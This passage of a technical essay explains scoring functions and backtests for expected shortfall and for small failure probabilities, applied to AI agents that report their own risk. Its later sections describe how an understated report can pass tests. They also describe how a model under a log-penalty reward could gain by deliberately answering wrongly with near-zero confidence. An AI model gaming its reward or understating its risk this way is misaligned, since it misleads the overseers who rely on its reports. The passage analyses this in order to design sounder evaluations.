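The existence of this family was a surprise, because Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that a non-elicitable quantity could join an elicitable pair only if the pair was a recoding of quantities that are each elicitable alone. The mean and variance are such a recoding, because they can be computed from the mean of $Y$ and the mean of $Y^2$. The quantile and expected shortfall are not, and Fissler and Ziegel used them to disprove the conjecture. They also proved that, under some smoothness conditions and apart from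 terms that depend only on the outcome, every strictly consistent score for the pair belongs to the family. None of these scores splits into one part for the quantile and another for the shortfall, so no other choice of parts would have made the simple sums in the previous section work.

### Which member to use

All the scores in the family rank the truth first, but they differ in how heavily they penalize other reports. Nolde and Ziegel use both the logarithm and the square root, $H(e)=\sqrt e$. When the quantile is correct, the square root penalizes overstating and understating by the same factor equally. The extra penalty for understatement comes from the logarithm, so the evaluator has to choose it deliberately. In their 2015 note, Fissler and colleagues instead suggest an exponential function, which is $H(e)=-\exp(-e)$ when losses are counted as positive.

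The table compares the three on two false reports from the example week. Both reports have the right quantile, so $G$ does not affect the figures.

| Choice of $H$ | Unit of loss | Excess for reporting 50 thousand | Excess for reporting 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | Any | 1.73 | 0.78 |
| Square root | Thousands | 3.82 | 4.68 |
| Exponential | Thousands | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ |
| Exponential | Millions | 0.011 | 0.153 |

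The logarithm ranks the understatement last. The square root ranks the overstatement last because, as a ratio, 1,000 is further from 208 than 50 is. The exponential changes its ranking when the evaluator switches from thousands of dollars to millions, and in thousands its score differences are too small for practical use.

A sensible score should not depend on the currency unit in this way. Nolde and Ziegel therefore recommend homogeneous scores, in which a change of unit multiplies every score difference by the same factor. With the logarithm that factor is 1, because a change of unit adds the same constant to every score, as *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)* (2017) points out. Going from thousands of dollars to dollars adds about 6.9, which turns the honest agent's 6.34 into 13.25, so a score is informative only when compared with the scores of other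 reports on the same losses.

The logarithm also gives equal weight to deployments of different sizes. If one agent handles sums 100 times larger than another, each receives a penalty of 0.31 for reporting half its true shortfall. With the square root, the larger agent's penalty would be ten times the smaller agent's. A regulator concerned with total damage might prefer the square root, but a developer testing how well a model estimates its own risks probably would not.

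Setting $G(v)=v$, which adds the ordinary quantile score, raises the penalty for the report (0, 210) from 0.01 to 0.11 but makes the score depend on units again. Setting $G(v)=\ln v$ would avoid the dependence on units, but it is undefined for a quantile of zero, which is the true value for any agent that causes losses in fewer than 5 per cent of weeks. Leaving $G$ out is simplest for such agents.

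An earlier proposal by Acerbi and Székely in 2014 has a more serious problem with rare failures. Because their score is quadratic in the shortfall, it would reward inflated quantiles on its own, so they add a quantile term with weight $W$ to offset this. The offset works only if expected shortfall is less than $W$ times the quantile. $W$ must exceed 20.8 in the example week, and 2,000 with a severe loss of 100,000. If the quantile is zero and the shortfall is positive, no value of $W$ is large enough.

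Because the logarithm has no lower bound, a reporter that believes losses are impossible can improve its score without limit by reporting ever smaller shortfalls. The evaluator can prevent this by setting a minimum report, such as 0.1, or a hundred dollars. A reporter whose true figure is lower does best by giving the minimum. The evaluator should also record losses before subtracting any earnings, since a profitable agent could otherwise have a negative expected shortfall, which has no logarithm.

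Researchers in finance regularly use the logarithmic version, under several names, but no single choice from the family has become standard. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) fits and evaluates forecasts with it, calling it the asymmetric Laplace score and crediting it to Taylor. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses it alongside two other members of the family, and *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) pairs $G(v)=v$ with a logistic function.

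Nolde and Ziegel note that in published data examples there was almost never a forecaster that won under every consistent score. The evaluator therefore has to choose a score, and should do so before seeing any reports. Otherwise a developer with several years of results could pick whichever consistent score gives it the best result, and any of them would be a legitimate choice.

### How many numbers a quantity needs

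A quantity that cannot be scored alone may still be computable from a few numbers that can be scored together. Frongillo and Kash define the quantity's elicitation complexity as the fewest such numbers needed. The complexity is 1 for the mean and the quantile, and 2 for the variance.

The definition needs a restriction, because a single real number can encode an entire distribution in its digits. An evaluator could ask for that number, decode it and apply a proper scoring rule, so every quantity would have complexity 1. Frongillo and Kash rule this out by allowing only identifiable reports. A report is identifiable if the true values are the ones that solve a set of equations, one for each reported number, that each set an expected value to zero. For the quantile, the equation sets the chance of a loss above $v$, minus 0.05, to zero.

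With this restriction, the complexity of expected shortfall is exactly 2 for sufficiently varied classes of distributions. The joint score shows that two reports are enough. To see why one is too few, suppose some set of scoreable reports determines the expected shortfall, and two loss distributions have the same true reports. By the mixture property, any mixture of the two has those reports as well, so it has the same expected shortfall as each of them. But if their quantiles differed, the mixture's expected shortfall would be higher than the average of their expected shortfalls. Their quantiles must therefore be the same. Any scoreable report that determines the expected shortfall thus also determines the quantile, and one identifiable number cannot determine both.

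A company might be willing to disclose its expected shortfall but want to keep the quantile confidential. To get credit for accuracy under a strictly consistent score, however, it has to disclose the quantile at least to whoever does the scoring.

The number of reports needed grows slowly as requests become more detailed. Suppose a regulator wants one weighted average of the expected shortfalls at 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent, so that extreme disasters get extra weight. Frongillo and Kash show that such an average over $k$ levels needs exactly $k+1$ reports, which here are the three quantiles and the average itself. If the regulator wants all three shortfalls separately, it can ask for a quantile and a shortfall at each level and add up the three joint scores.

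### Other measures of the tail

The worst 5 per cent of cases form a loss distribution in their own right, and expected shortfall is its mean. Other summaries of that distribution are possible, and Fissler and colleagues show how to score many of them together with the quantile. Start with a strictly consistent score $S^*(x,y)$ for the ordinary version of the summary, such as the mean. If $S^*$ always increases with the loss $y$, then

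$$S^*(x,v)+\frac{\max\{S^*(x,y)-S^*(x,v),\,0\}}{0.05}$$

is strictly consistent for the quantile $v$ and the tail summary $x$. This is the reserve formula again, with scores in place of losses. If $S^*(x,y)=y/x+\ln x$, which is a strictly consistent score for the mean of a positive loss, the result is the joint score used throughout this section.

Squared error caused so much trouble because it violates the requirement that $S^*$ increase with the loss. It falls as the loss rises towards the report and grows only once the loss exceeds the report. Adding a term that depends only on the loss can sometimes repair such a score without changing which report is best. For squared error, this works if the evaluator caps reports at some maximum $M$ and losses are never negative, since $(x-y)^2+2My$ then always increases with $y$. Without a cap, no added term can make the score increase with the loss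 for every possible report.

The same method covers the expectile of the tail, which Fissler and colleagues present as a new result, and ratios of two averages, such as the mean squared loss divided by the mean loss. This ratio is an average loss that weights each week by the money lost in it, so it measures how large the week's loss was when a typical dollar was lost. For the worst 5 per cent of outcomes in the example week, it is about 962, compared with an expected shortfall of 208, because nearly all the money is lost in the weeks that cost 1,000.

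The method does not work for every measure of tail risk. Banks use one called CoVaR, a quantile of one institution's losses given that another institution is doing exceptionally badly. The counterpart for AI would be a quantile of one agent's losses in the weeks when a company's other agents do worst, which matters if they all run on the same model and share its faults. This measure involves two outcomes, and Fissler and colleagues cite a proof that it is generally not elicitable, even when reported together with the quantile that defines the bad weeks.

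### Asking an AI system for the pair

As of December 2026, no published work appears to use the joint score as a reward or metric for a language model's own reports of risk. The closest work applies the minimum formula to a model's behaviour. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to improve the worst share of its responses, and the user chooses the size of that share. A second network predicts the threshold at which the bad tail begins for each prompt. Training adjusts both networks to optimise the expression from the reserve example, with rewards in place of losses. The resulting model came close to the performance of models trained separately for each level of risk. It does not report how bad its tail is, although the threshold network learns something close to the quantile that such a report would include.

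*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates tail risk without using the model's own report, by combining the observed quantiles of scores given to a sample of responses. This requires a sample large enough to include tail outcomes, whereas a report from the model could in principle use information the model has about the task at hand.

Training on the joint score may be difficult. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) describes earlier work that trained a shared neural network on these scores to predict both numbers, and notes that the objective is neither smooth nor convex. With the logarithmic version, a model could avoid some of this by reporting the logarithm of its shortfall, because for a fixed quantile and a positive cost the score is convex in $\ln e$, though not in $e$. The score would still have a kink where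 the loss equals the reported quantile.

The developer only needs the system to state two numbers before each run or each week, the 95 per cent quantile and the expected shortfall of a loss. The developer defines the loss in advance, including its unit and the period it covers, and stores both numbers with the time, the model version and the task. A system that can tell risky work from safe work should give a new pair each time, because the score rewards the extra information. In the coin toss between the two agents, a reporter that knows which agent will run has an expected score of 6.34, and one that doesn't know can do no better than 6.66.

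Afterwards the developer has to record the actual loss in every period, including the zeros. Ordinary incident logs leave out the zeros, which makes the best report too high. Among the weeks in which the example agent causes any loss, one in six has a loss of 1,000, so a score computed from the incident log alone would make (1,000, 1,000) the best report. Capping the recorded losses has the opposite effect. If the developer records every loss above 100 as 100, the best report becomes (10, 28), and an agent that honestly reported an expected shortfall of 208 would seem to be overstating its risk.

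## Testing expected shortfall reports against outcomes

An evaluator with a record of reports and losses can test the reports in two ways, both of which banks call backtests. An absolute backtest checks for evidence that the reports were wrong, while a comparative backtest checks whether they were better than a simpler baseline, such as figures computed from past losses. Expected shortfall has no scoring function of its own, which matters only for comparative backtests, but for several years many people in finance thought it ruled out any backtest.

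### The dispute over bank capital rules

In October 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed basing capital requirements on expected shortfall instead of value at risk. Critics objected that nobody could backtest expected shortfall because it isn't elicitable. The committee kept value at risk for backtesting, so the measure that determined a bank's capital would not be the one used to check its model.

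Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, replied that elicitability has nothing to do with checking whether a report is correct. The quantile is elicitable, yet bank regulators don't use a scoring function to backtest it. They count the days on which the loss exceeds the reported quantile and compare that count with the expected number. For expected shortfall, one of the paper's three tests adds up the losses beyond the quantile. With losses $y_t$ over $n$ periods, and reports $v_t$ for the quantile and $e_t$ for the shortfall, it computes

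$$Z=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t:\,y_t>v_t}\frac{y_t}{0.05\,e_t}.$$

The expected value of $Z$ is zero when the reports are correct and negative when they understate risk. If the reported quantile is right but the reported shortfall is half the true figure, the expected value is −1. The formula is for continuous losses. When many losses equal the quantile exactly, the test gives those losses partial weight.

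In simulations of 250 trading days at the 97.5 per cent level, this test detected errors more often than the standard check, which counts days with losses beyond the 99 per cent quantile. When every loss was 22 per cent larger than forecast, this test detected the error in 52 per cent of runs and the count in 37 per cent, with a false alarm rate of about 4 per cent for both. A heavier tail with unchanged variance was much harder to detect. It put the true shortfall 15 per cent above the reported figure, but this test detected the error in only 9 per cent of runs and the count in 7 per cent.

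A negative $Z$ can also result from bad luck. To judge how unlikely it is, the evaluator has to simulate $Z$ from the reporter's own forecast, so it must ask for the whole tail of that forecast as well as the two numbers. Acerbi and Székely found that banks could skip this step, because a cut-off of −0.7 gave about 5 per cent false alarms for most of the distributions they tried. The cut-off would work less well for the agent in the example week, whose true expected shortfall at the 97.5 per cent level is 406. Even if the agent reports that figure honestly, $Z$ falls below the cut-off whenever 250 weeks contain five or more losses of 1,000, which happens 11 per cent of the time.

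In their 2015 note, Fissler and colleagues agreed that a test of correctness doesn't need elicitability, but argued that regulators need more than such a test. A bank whose model fails has to fall back on the regulator's standard method, which might fail the same test or be worse than the bank's model. Choosing between the model and the standard method requires a consistent scoring function, such as the joint score. In *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts Using Multi-Objective Elicitability*, Fissler and Hoga (2021) state more generally that validating a model requires identifiability, while comparing models requires elicitability.

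Acerbi and Székely later qualified their claim. In the meantime, international insurance supervisors had chosen value at risk for their capital standard, partly because they saw no backtest for expected shortfall. In *General properties of backtestable statistics*, Acerbi and Székely (2017) call a quantity backtestable if some function of the report and the outcome has an expected value that is zero when the report is true and rises with the report. Expected shortfall doesn't meet this definition, but it comes close enough to be useful. Their test, which they call a ridge backtest, subtracts the week's reserve cost $a(v,y)$ from the previous section from the reported shortfall. With the right quantile, this difference averages zero for an honest shortfall and is negative on average for an understated one. A wrong quantile can only lower that average, so it cannot make an understated shortfall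 look honest.

Comparing scores doesn't show whether a report overstates or understates the risk. Under the logarithmic joint score, reporting half the true shortfall carries an average penalty of 0.31, while reporting three times the true figure carries one of 0.43. A comparison would rank the report that understates the risk higher, which a safety regulator might not want.

### The comparative test step by step

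For each period, the evaluator computes the joint score of the agent's report and subtracts the score of the baseline's report $(v_t^*,e_t^*)$ on the same loss:

$$d_t=S(v_t,e_t,y_t)-S(v_t^*,e_t^*,y_t).$$

A negative difference means that the agent did better. The evaluator then averages the differences and divides by the standard error of that average,

$$T=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of the differences. If large losses come in clusters, the estimate has to allow for correlation between periods, as Nolde and Ziegel do. In a long enough series, $T$ is approximately standard normal when the two methods are equally good. Statisticians call this a Diebold–Mariano test.

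The evaluator also has to decide what to presume until the data show otherwise. One option is to presume that the agent's reports are at least as good as the baseline's and reject them only if $T$ is above 1.645, the 5 per cent cut-off, so the regulator has to prove that they are worse. The stricter option is to presume that they are at most as good and accept them only if $T$ is below −1.645, so the developer has to prove that they are better, as a drug company does in a clinical trial.

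Fissler and colleagues use the two presumptions to define three zones. Reports with $T$ below −1.645 are green and pass under either presumption, and those above 1.645 are red and fail under either. Reports in between are yellow, and whether they pass depends on which presumption is used.

### An informed and an uninformed forecaster

The same note tests the method in a simulation. Each day's loss is normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean $m$, which is drawn daily from a standard normal distribution. The informed forecaster knows $m$ and reports a 97.5 per cent quantile of $m+1.96$ and an expected shortfall of $m+2.34$. The uninformed forecaster knows only that losses over the long run have mean 0 and variance 2, so it reports 2.77 and 3.31 every day. The simulation has 10,000 runs of 250 days each, about a year of trading.

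In Scenario A the bank is the informed forecaster and the regulator's standard method is the uninformed one. Scenario B reverses the roles. The table gives the percentage of runs in each zone. For the absolute tests, yellow is evidence that the bank's reports are wrong, and red is stronger evidence.

| Test | A: green | A: yellow | A: red | B: green | B: yellow | B: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
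| Absolute, 99 per cent quantile | 89.35 | 10.65 | 0.00 | 89.33 | 10.67 | 0.00 |
| Absolute, expected shortfall | 93.62 | 6.36 | 0.02 | 93.80 | 6.18 | 0.02 |
| Comparative, 99 per cent quantile | 88.23 | 11.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.77 | 88.23 |
| Comparative, quantile and shortfall | 87.22 | 12.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.78 | 87.22 |

The absolute tests pass the uninformed bank as often as the informed one. The uninformed bank's reports are correct given what it knows, since losses exceed 2.77 on 2.5 per cent of days and average 3.31 when they do. The comparative test puts the uninformed bank in the red zone in 87 per cent of runs and never in the green zone. The figures for the two scenarios mirror each other because swapping the forecasters only changes the sign of $T$.

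These conditions are favourable for the comparison because normal losses have thin tails, so no single day dominates the average, and the information gap between the forecasters is large. Nolde and Ziegel tried a harder case, with volatility that changes over time and nine rival methods that had to estimate it. Over 250 days, the forecaster who knew the true process had a better joint score than any given rival in 70 to 85 per cent of 1,000 runs. That forecaster came last in one unusually calm run. In their main simulation, rankings became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 days.

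They also show why an evaluator shouldn't rank methods by an absolute test. A forecaster with the true model competed against three that used only the last 250, 500 or 1,000 losses. One common absolute statistic is the average gap between the reported shortfall and the losses beyond the quantile, scaled by volatility. It should be near zero, but over 5,000 days it was 0.06 for the method with 250 past losses and 0.14 for the true model. The joint score ranked the true model first.

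### 250 batches of agent tasks

Suppose an AI agent works in batches of tasks and reports the 95 per cent quantile and expected shortfall of its loss before each batch. The developer records the loss from every batch and uses the quantile and shortfall of earlier batches as the baseline. The worst 5 per cent of 250 batches is 12.5 batches. If losses follow the example week's distribution, most of these are losses of only 10. An average of 2.5 batches have losses of 1,000, and 8 per cent of such series have no loss that large. Splitting the same work into smaller batches would give more observations without increasing the number of disasters.

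The same scarcity makes the baseline unreliable. The expected shortfall it gives from a history of 250 batches is about 10 if the history contains no loss of 1,000, 89 if it contains one and 248 if it contains three. The true value is 208. An agent could look good only because the baseline's history contained no loss of 1,000, so the evaluator should use a longer history and set a minimum report for the baseline too.

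Suppose the history is long enough for the baseline to report the true pair, (10, 208), and the agent understates its shortfall by reporting (10, 50). The expected score difference is 1.73 in the baseline's favour, but its standard error over 250 batches is 1.89. The result depends almost entirely on how many large losses occur:

| Losses of 1,000 in 250 batches | Probability | Average score difference | $T$ |
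|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | −1.27 | Undefined |
| 1 | 20% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 26% | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 21% | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 13% | 3.54 | 1.48 |
| 5 or more | 11% | 4.74 or more | 1.78 or more |

The test puts the agent in the red zone only 11 per cent of the time. In the 29 per cent of series with at most one large loss, the agent even gets the better average score. If there is no large loss, the agent scores better in every batch by the same margin. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the understated report appears certain to be better.

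When one loss dominates the series, a larger loss doesn't make the test more decisive, because it raises the average difference and the standard error in the same proportion and $T$ stays near 1. With $k$ equally large losses, $T$ is about $\sqrt k$, minus any reduction from the quiet batches. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) states more generally that the effective sample size is the number of exceedances, the cases in which the loss passes the reported limit.

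That paper's simulations compared forecasts of intervals. When the narrower interval had fewer than 25 expected misses, tests using the usual normal cut-offs wrongly favoured it more than twice as often as they should have. If losses are continuous, a correct 95 per cent quantile reaches 25 expected exceedances after 500 batches, but the example agent needs 2,500 batches to reach 25 expected losses of 1,000. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* likewise found that comparative tests had little power against models that understate risk at the most extreme levels. With up to two years of data, the tests also gave a noticeable number of significant results in the wrong direction.

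With so few disasters, the result in most cases depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator has to prove that the agent is worse than the baseline, the agent that reports 50 will pass in 89 per cent of series. If the developer has to prove that its agent is better, an honest agent will fail in 89 per cent of series when compared with a baseline of (10, 50).

Knowledge of which tasks are dangerous is just as hard to demonstrate. Suppose half the batches have a 0.2 per cent chance of the large loss and the other half a 1.8 per cent chance. An agent that can tell them apart reports shortfalls of 49.6 and 366.4, while the baseline always reports 208. The agent's expected score is better by 0.43, but the standard error over 250 batches is 0.66. The expected advantage would reach 1.645 standard errors only after about 1,500 batches, and even then the observed advantage would reach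 that threshold only about half the time.

An absolute test can do better against a crude understatement if the evaluator knows the size of the large loss. If that loss is always 1,000, a report of (10, 50) implies that it happens about once in 500 batches. The probability of three or more such losses in 250 batches would then be only 1.5 per cent. At the true rate of 1 in 100, it is 46 per cent, so an evaluator who rejects the report after three large losses catches the agent almost half the time.

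Errors in the quantile are much easier to find. For an agent with continuous losses, one test rejects the reports if 19 or more of 250 batches exceed the reported quantile. A correct quantile fails this test about 5 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of batches exceed the quantile instead of 5 per cent, the test detects the error about 92 per cent of the time. A year of batches can therefore show that an agent has moderate losses more often than its reports imply, but it provides little evidence about the size of its rare disasters.

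Nolde and Ziegel recommend that bank regulators first apply an absolute test and then compare the models that pass with a standard model. They argue that an absolute test alone is not enough, because a bank could look for the passing model that requires the least capital. A developer with several ways to produce a risk report could likewise choose the most favorable one that passes.

### Tests that can run continuously

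An evaluator of a deployed agent would probably check the record every week and act as soon as it seemed alarming. With an ordinary test, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. A newer kind of absolute test avoids this by treating the evidence as the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against the reports. If the reports are correct, the gambler's expected capital is at most its starting value of 1, no matter when the evaluator stops, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent.

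For a report $(v,e)$ with the correct quantile, a bet on each batch pays $\max(y-v,0)/[0.05(e-v)]$ per unit staked. Under the honest report (10, 208), a loss of 1,000 pays 100 and happens once in 100 batches, so the bet is fair. Under (10, 50), which understates the expected shortfall, the same loss pays 495. A gambler who stakes 1 per cent of their capital on every batch loses the stake in each quiet batch and multiplies their capital by 5.94 when a large loss comes. At the average rate of growth, the capital takes about 380 batches to reach 20 times its starting value.

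*On E-Backtesting* (2026) finds that such tests need considerably fewer observations at the 95 per cent level than at the 99 per cent level. Comparisons can also be monitored continuously. *Comparing tail forecasts* offers a method whose guarantee holds at every sample size, but in its simulations the method needed two to three times as many rounds as the Diebold–Mariano test to reach the same power.

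*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the betting test to reporters who disclose only the shortfall. The evaluator computes the gambler's capital for every combination of quantile and model parameters that the test's assumptions allow, and uses the lowest value. The evaluator can therefore apply an absolute test to a company that keeps its quantile confidential, if the evaluator assumes a model of how the company's losses change over time.

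## Scoring very small failure probabilities

For rare failures, a strictly proper score may favour the truth by only a tiny margin. Suppose an agent destroys a customer's data in 1 task out of 1,000 and reports a probability of 1 in 10,000. Under the Brier score, this tenfold understatement has an expected cost of (0.001 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0000008. Under the log score, the expected cost is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999}\approx 0.0014,$$

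about 1,700 times as much.

Multiplying the Brier score by 1,700 would close the gap with the log score, but a failure would then cost the developer far more. Suppose an evaluator pays a developer according to its score on a single task, and $1,000 of extra testing would correct the report. For the testing to pay for itself, one point of Brier score has to be worth about $1.2 billion, and a failure after the false report would cost the developer nearly all of that. A point of log score has to be worth only about $710,000, and the same failure would cost about $6.6 million. Because an evaluator could strengthen any score by scaling it up, *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) sets fixed bounds and looks for the proper score within them that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to make an effort. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies an expert who can flip a biased coin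 as often as they like, at a fixed price per flip, before stating its chance of heads. It finds the proper score that minimizes an index of the expected error in the expert's report.

A proper score needs large penalties to make understating a very small risk lose a meaningful number of points on average. When a task succeeds, a lower reported failure probability scores at least as well as a higher one, so understating the risk loses points only when the task fails. The expected loss from understating is therefore at most the failure probability times the penalty for a failure. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of one point requires a penalty of at least 1,000 points when the failure happens.

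### Where each score is sensitive

A user might let the agent act only if its reported failure probability is below some cutoff $t$. Suppose the user loses $t$ by blocking a task that would have gone well and $1-t$ by allowing a task that fails. With these losses, blocking is better exactly when the true probability $q$ is above $t$. A false report $p$ therefore does harm only if the cutoff lies between $p$ and $q$. If $p<t<q$, the user wrongly allows the task and expects to lose $q(1-t)$ instead of $(1-q)t$, a difference of $q-t$.

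Different users have different cutoffs. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, build on earlier theorems to show that essentially every proper score for a yes/no outcome adds up these losses over all cutoffs. The scores differ only in the weight $\omega(t)$ that they give to each cutoff. For an understated report, the divergence is

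$$\int_p^q (q-t)\,\omega(t)\,dt,$$

and for an overstated one it is the integral of $(t-q)\,\omega(t)$ from $q$ to $p$. For small errors this is about $\tfrac12\omega(q)(p-q)^2$, so the weight at the true probability determines how strongly the score discourages a slightly false report.

The table compares four scores on an error in the middle of the scale and on the tenfold understatement. The boosting loss comes from a machine-learning method that combines many simple classifiers. The Itakura–Saito loss gives a penalty of $r-\ln r-1$, where $r=q/p$. The joint score for expected shortfall gives the same penalty when the reported quantile is right.

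| Score | Weight $\omega(t)$ | Expected cost of reporting 0.4 when the truth is 0.5 | Expected cost of reporting 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 | Penalty if a failure follows a report of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $2$ | 0.010 | 0.0000008 | 1.0 |
| Log | $1/[t(1-t)]$ | 0.020 | 0.0014 | 9.2 |
| Boosting | $1/(2[t(1-t)]^{3/2})$ | 0.021 | 0.047 | 100 |
| Itakura–Saito | $1/t^2$ | 0.027 | 6.7 | 9,990 |

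The four scores are within a factor of three of each other in the middle of the scale but differ by a factor of eight million near zero.

The choice of scoring rule can also change which forecaster looks best. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers scored ten people who forecast the same 21 yes/no questions about world events. The forecaster who came third under the Brier score came last under the log score because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15.

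A score designed for low probabilities may still be weak at very low ones. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for training a language model to forecast, including a score with weight $72\,t(1-t)^7$, chosen to emphasise the lower part of the scale. The weight peaks at $t=0.125$ and falls to zero at $t=0$. For the failure with probability 1 in 1,000, this score's expected penalty for the tenfold understatement is about 1/35 of the penalty under a Brier score with the same total weight.

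It also matters whether the agent reports its chance of failure or its chance of success. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a hybrid of the Brier and log scores that grades a model's confidence $c$ in its answer. The hybrid's weight is $1/(1-c)$, which is large when the stated chance of failure is small. At high confidence it behaves much like the log score, and at low confidence its incentive for honest reporting is about half that of the Brier score. If a developer replaced $c$ with the probability of failure, the score would be most sensitive to agents that almost always fail.

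### Clipping

The log score gives an infinite penalty when a failure follows a report of zero. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, still favours it for reporters who are not risk-neutral, because in many situations it distorts their reports least. To keep the penalty finite, developers clip reports before scoring them, raising any report below a chosen floor to that floor. Turtel and colleagues use a floor of 0.001, which limits the log penalty to about 6.9, below the penalty of 8 that they give for an answer without a readable forecast. They acknowledge that the floor weakens the penalty for overconfidence in the tail.

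Clipping gives every report at or below the floor the same score, so an agent gains nothing by reporting a risk in that range accurately. With a floor of 0.001, the agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks can report 1 in 10,000, or zero, and score the same as if it had reported the truth. An agent whose risk is 1 in a million can likewise report 1 in 2,000 without changing its score. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which trains a model with a clipped log reward, notes that the model can't learn to tell such probabilities apart. Clipping sets the weight $\omega(t)$ to zero below the floor, so the score remains proper but is no longer strictly proper.

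An evaluator who only wants to grade reports can choose a much lower floor, because the maximum log penalty grows slowly as the floor drops. A floor of 1 in a million caps the penalty at 13.8, and a floor of 1 in a billion caps it at 20.7.

A bounded score matters more when the model can influence the outcome it forecasts. It can do so under Damani and colleagues' reward, which is correctness minus a Brier penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that with a log penalty instead, the model could do better by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating almost no confidence in them. Suppose an honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being right and the model reports that chance. With the log penalty, its expected reward is 0.1 − 0.325 = −0.225, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt gets 0.1 − 0.09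 = 0.01, which is better than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

An evaluator can base the floor on the decisions that depend on the report rather than on numerical convenience. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives versions of the Brier and log scores that cover only a bounded range of decision cutoffs. Suppose no user would tolerate a failure probability above 1 in 100, and all would treat any report below 1 in 10,000 the same way. A log score restricted to that range still penalizes the tenfold understatement by 0.0014 on average, but its penalty for a failure is never more than 4.6.

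### Samples without failures

The penalties so far have been expected values, but an evaluator has only a finite record. If $k$ of $n$ similar trials fail and one probability is reported for all of them, the report with the best average score is $k/n$ under every strictly proper score, because the average score over the record equals the expected score at a failure rate of $k/n$. If no trials fail, the best-scoring report is therefore zero.

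Records with no failures are common when the failure probability is very small. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures is 90 per cent in 100 trials and 37 per cent in 1,000, and it takes 2,995 trials for that chance to fall below 5 per cent. When a record has no failures, a report of 1 in 10,000 scores better than a report of the true probability, and a report of zero scores better still.

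A developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, that many trials would produce no failures at most 5 per cent of the time. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,740 trials to make the same claim. A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Catching the agent that reports 1 in 10,000 takes a similar effort. An evaluator could run 3,000 trials and reject the report after two or more failures. This test would reject a true report about 4 per cent of the time, and would reject the report 80 per cent of the time if the real rate were 1 in 1,000. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so telling 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million takes 3 million trials.

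The log score gives a stronger incentive but still needs a lot of data. In a Diebold–Mariano comparison with the understated report, the true probability's expected advantage reaches 1.645 standard errors after about 7,300 trials under the log score and about 13,400 under the Brier score. The expected difference in scores is 1,700 times larger under the log score, but the noise is also much larger because both depend on the same few failures.

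### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

An evaluator who already has a good estimate of the true probability can compute the divergence between the report and that estimate without waiting for failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did this for small language models. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often it produced a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. They then used tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 to test estimation methods that need less compute.

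Wu and Hilton graded the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. A tenfold understatement therefore gives a loss of 6.7 whether the truth is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, which many of the methods often return, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, $ax^c+b$, in which $b$ makes the zeros positive.

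Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real deployment. Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, leaves the estimates as they are and changes the weight function to

$$\omega(t)=(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight rises towards zero. The small positive shift $\varepsilon$ stops the weight from becoming infinite there, so the penalty for an estimate of zero is finite. With $\alpha=2$, for instance, that penalty is

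$$\frac{q}{\varepsilon}-\ln\!\left(1+\frac{q}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The penalty for an estimate of zero can still be very large. In their main experiment with $\alpha=2$, Parulekar and Liu set $\varepsilon$ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event then receives a penalty of about 3 million, compared with 6.7 for a tenfold understatement. The average score of a method that often returns zero therefore depends largely on the evaluator's choice of $\varepsilon$. A much larger $\varepsilon$ would reduce the penalty, but it would also flatten the weight across the small probabilities that the evaluator wants to distinguish.

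Without the shift, the divergence for a given relative error is proportional to $q^{2-\alpha}$, so unless $\alpha$ is 2, common and rare events would have very unequal influence on a plain average. Parulekar and Liu cancel this effect by multiplying each event's divergence by $q^{\alpha-2}$. The table shows the resulting penalties, without the shift, for two errors of the same ratio.

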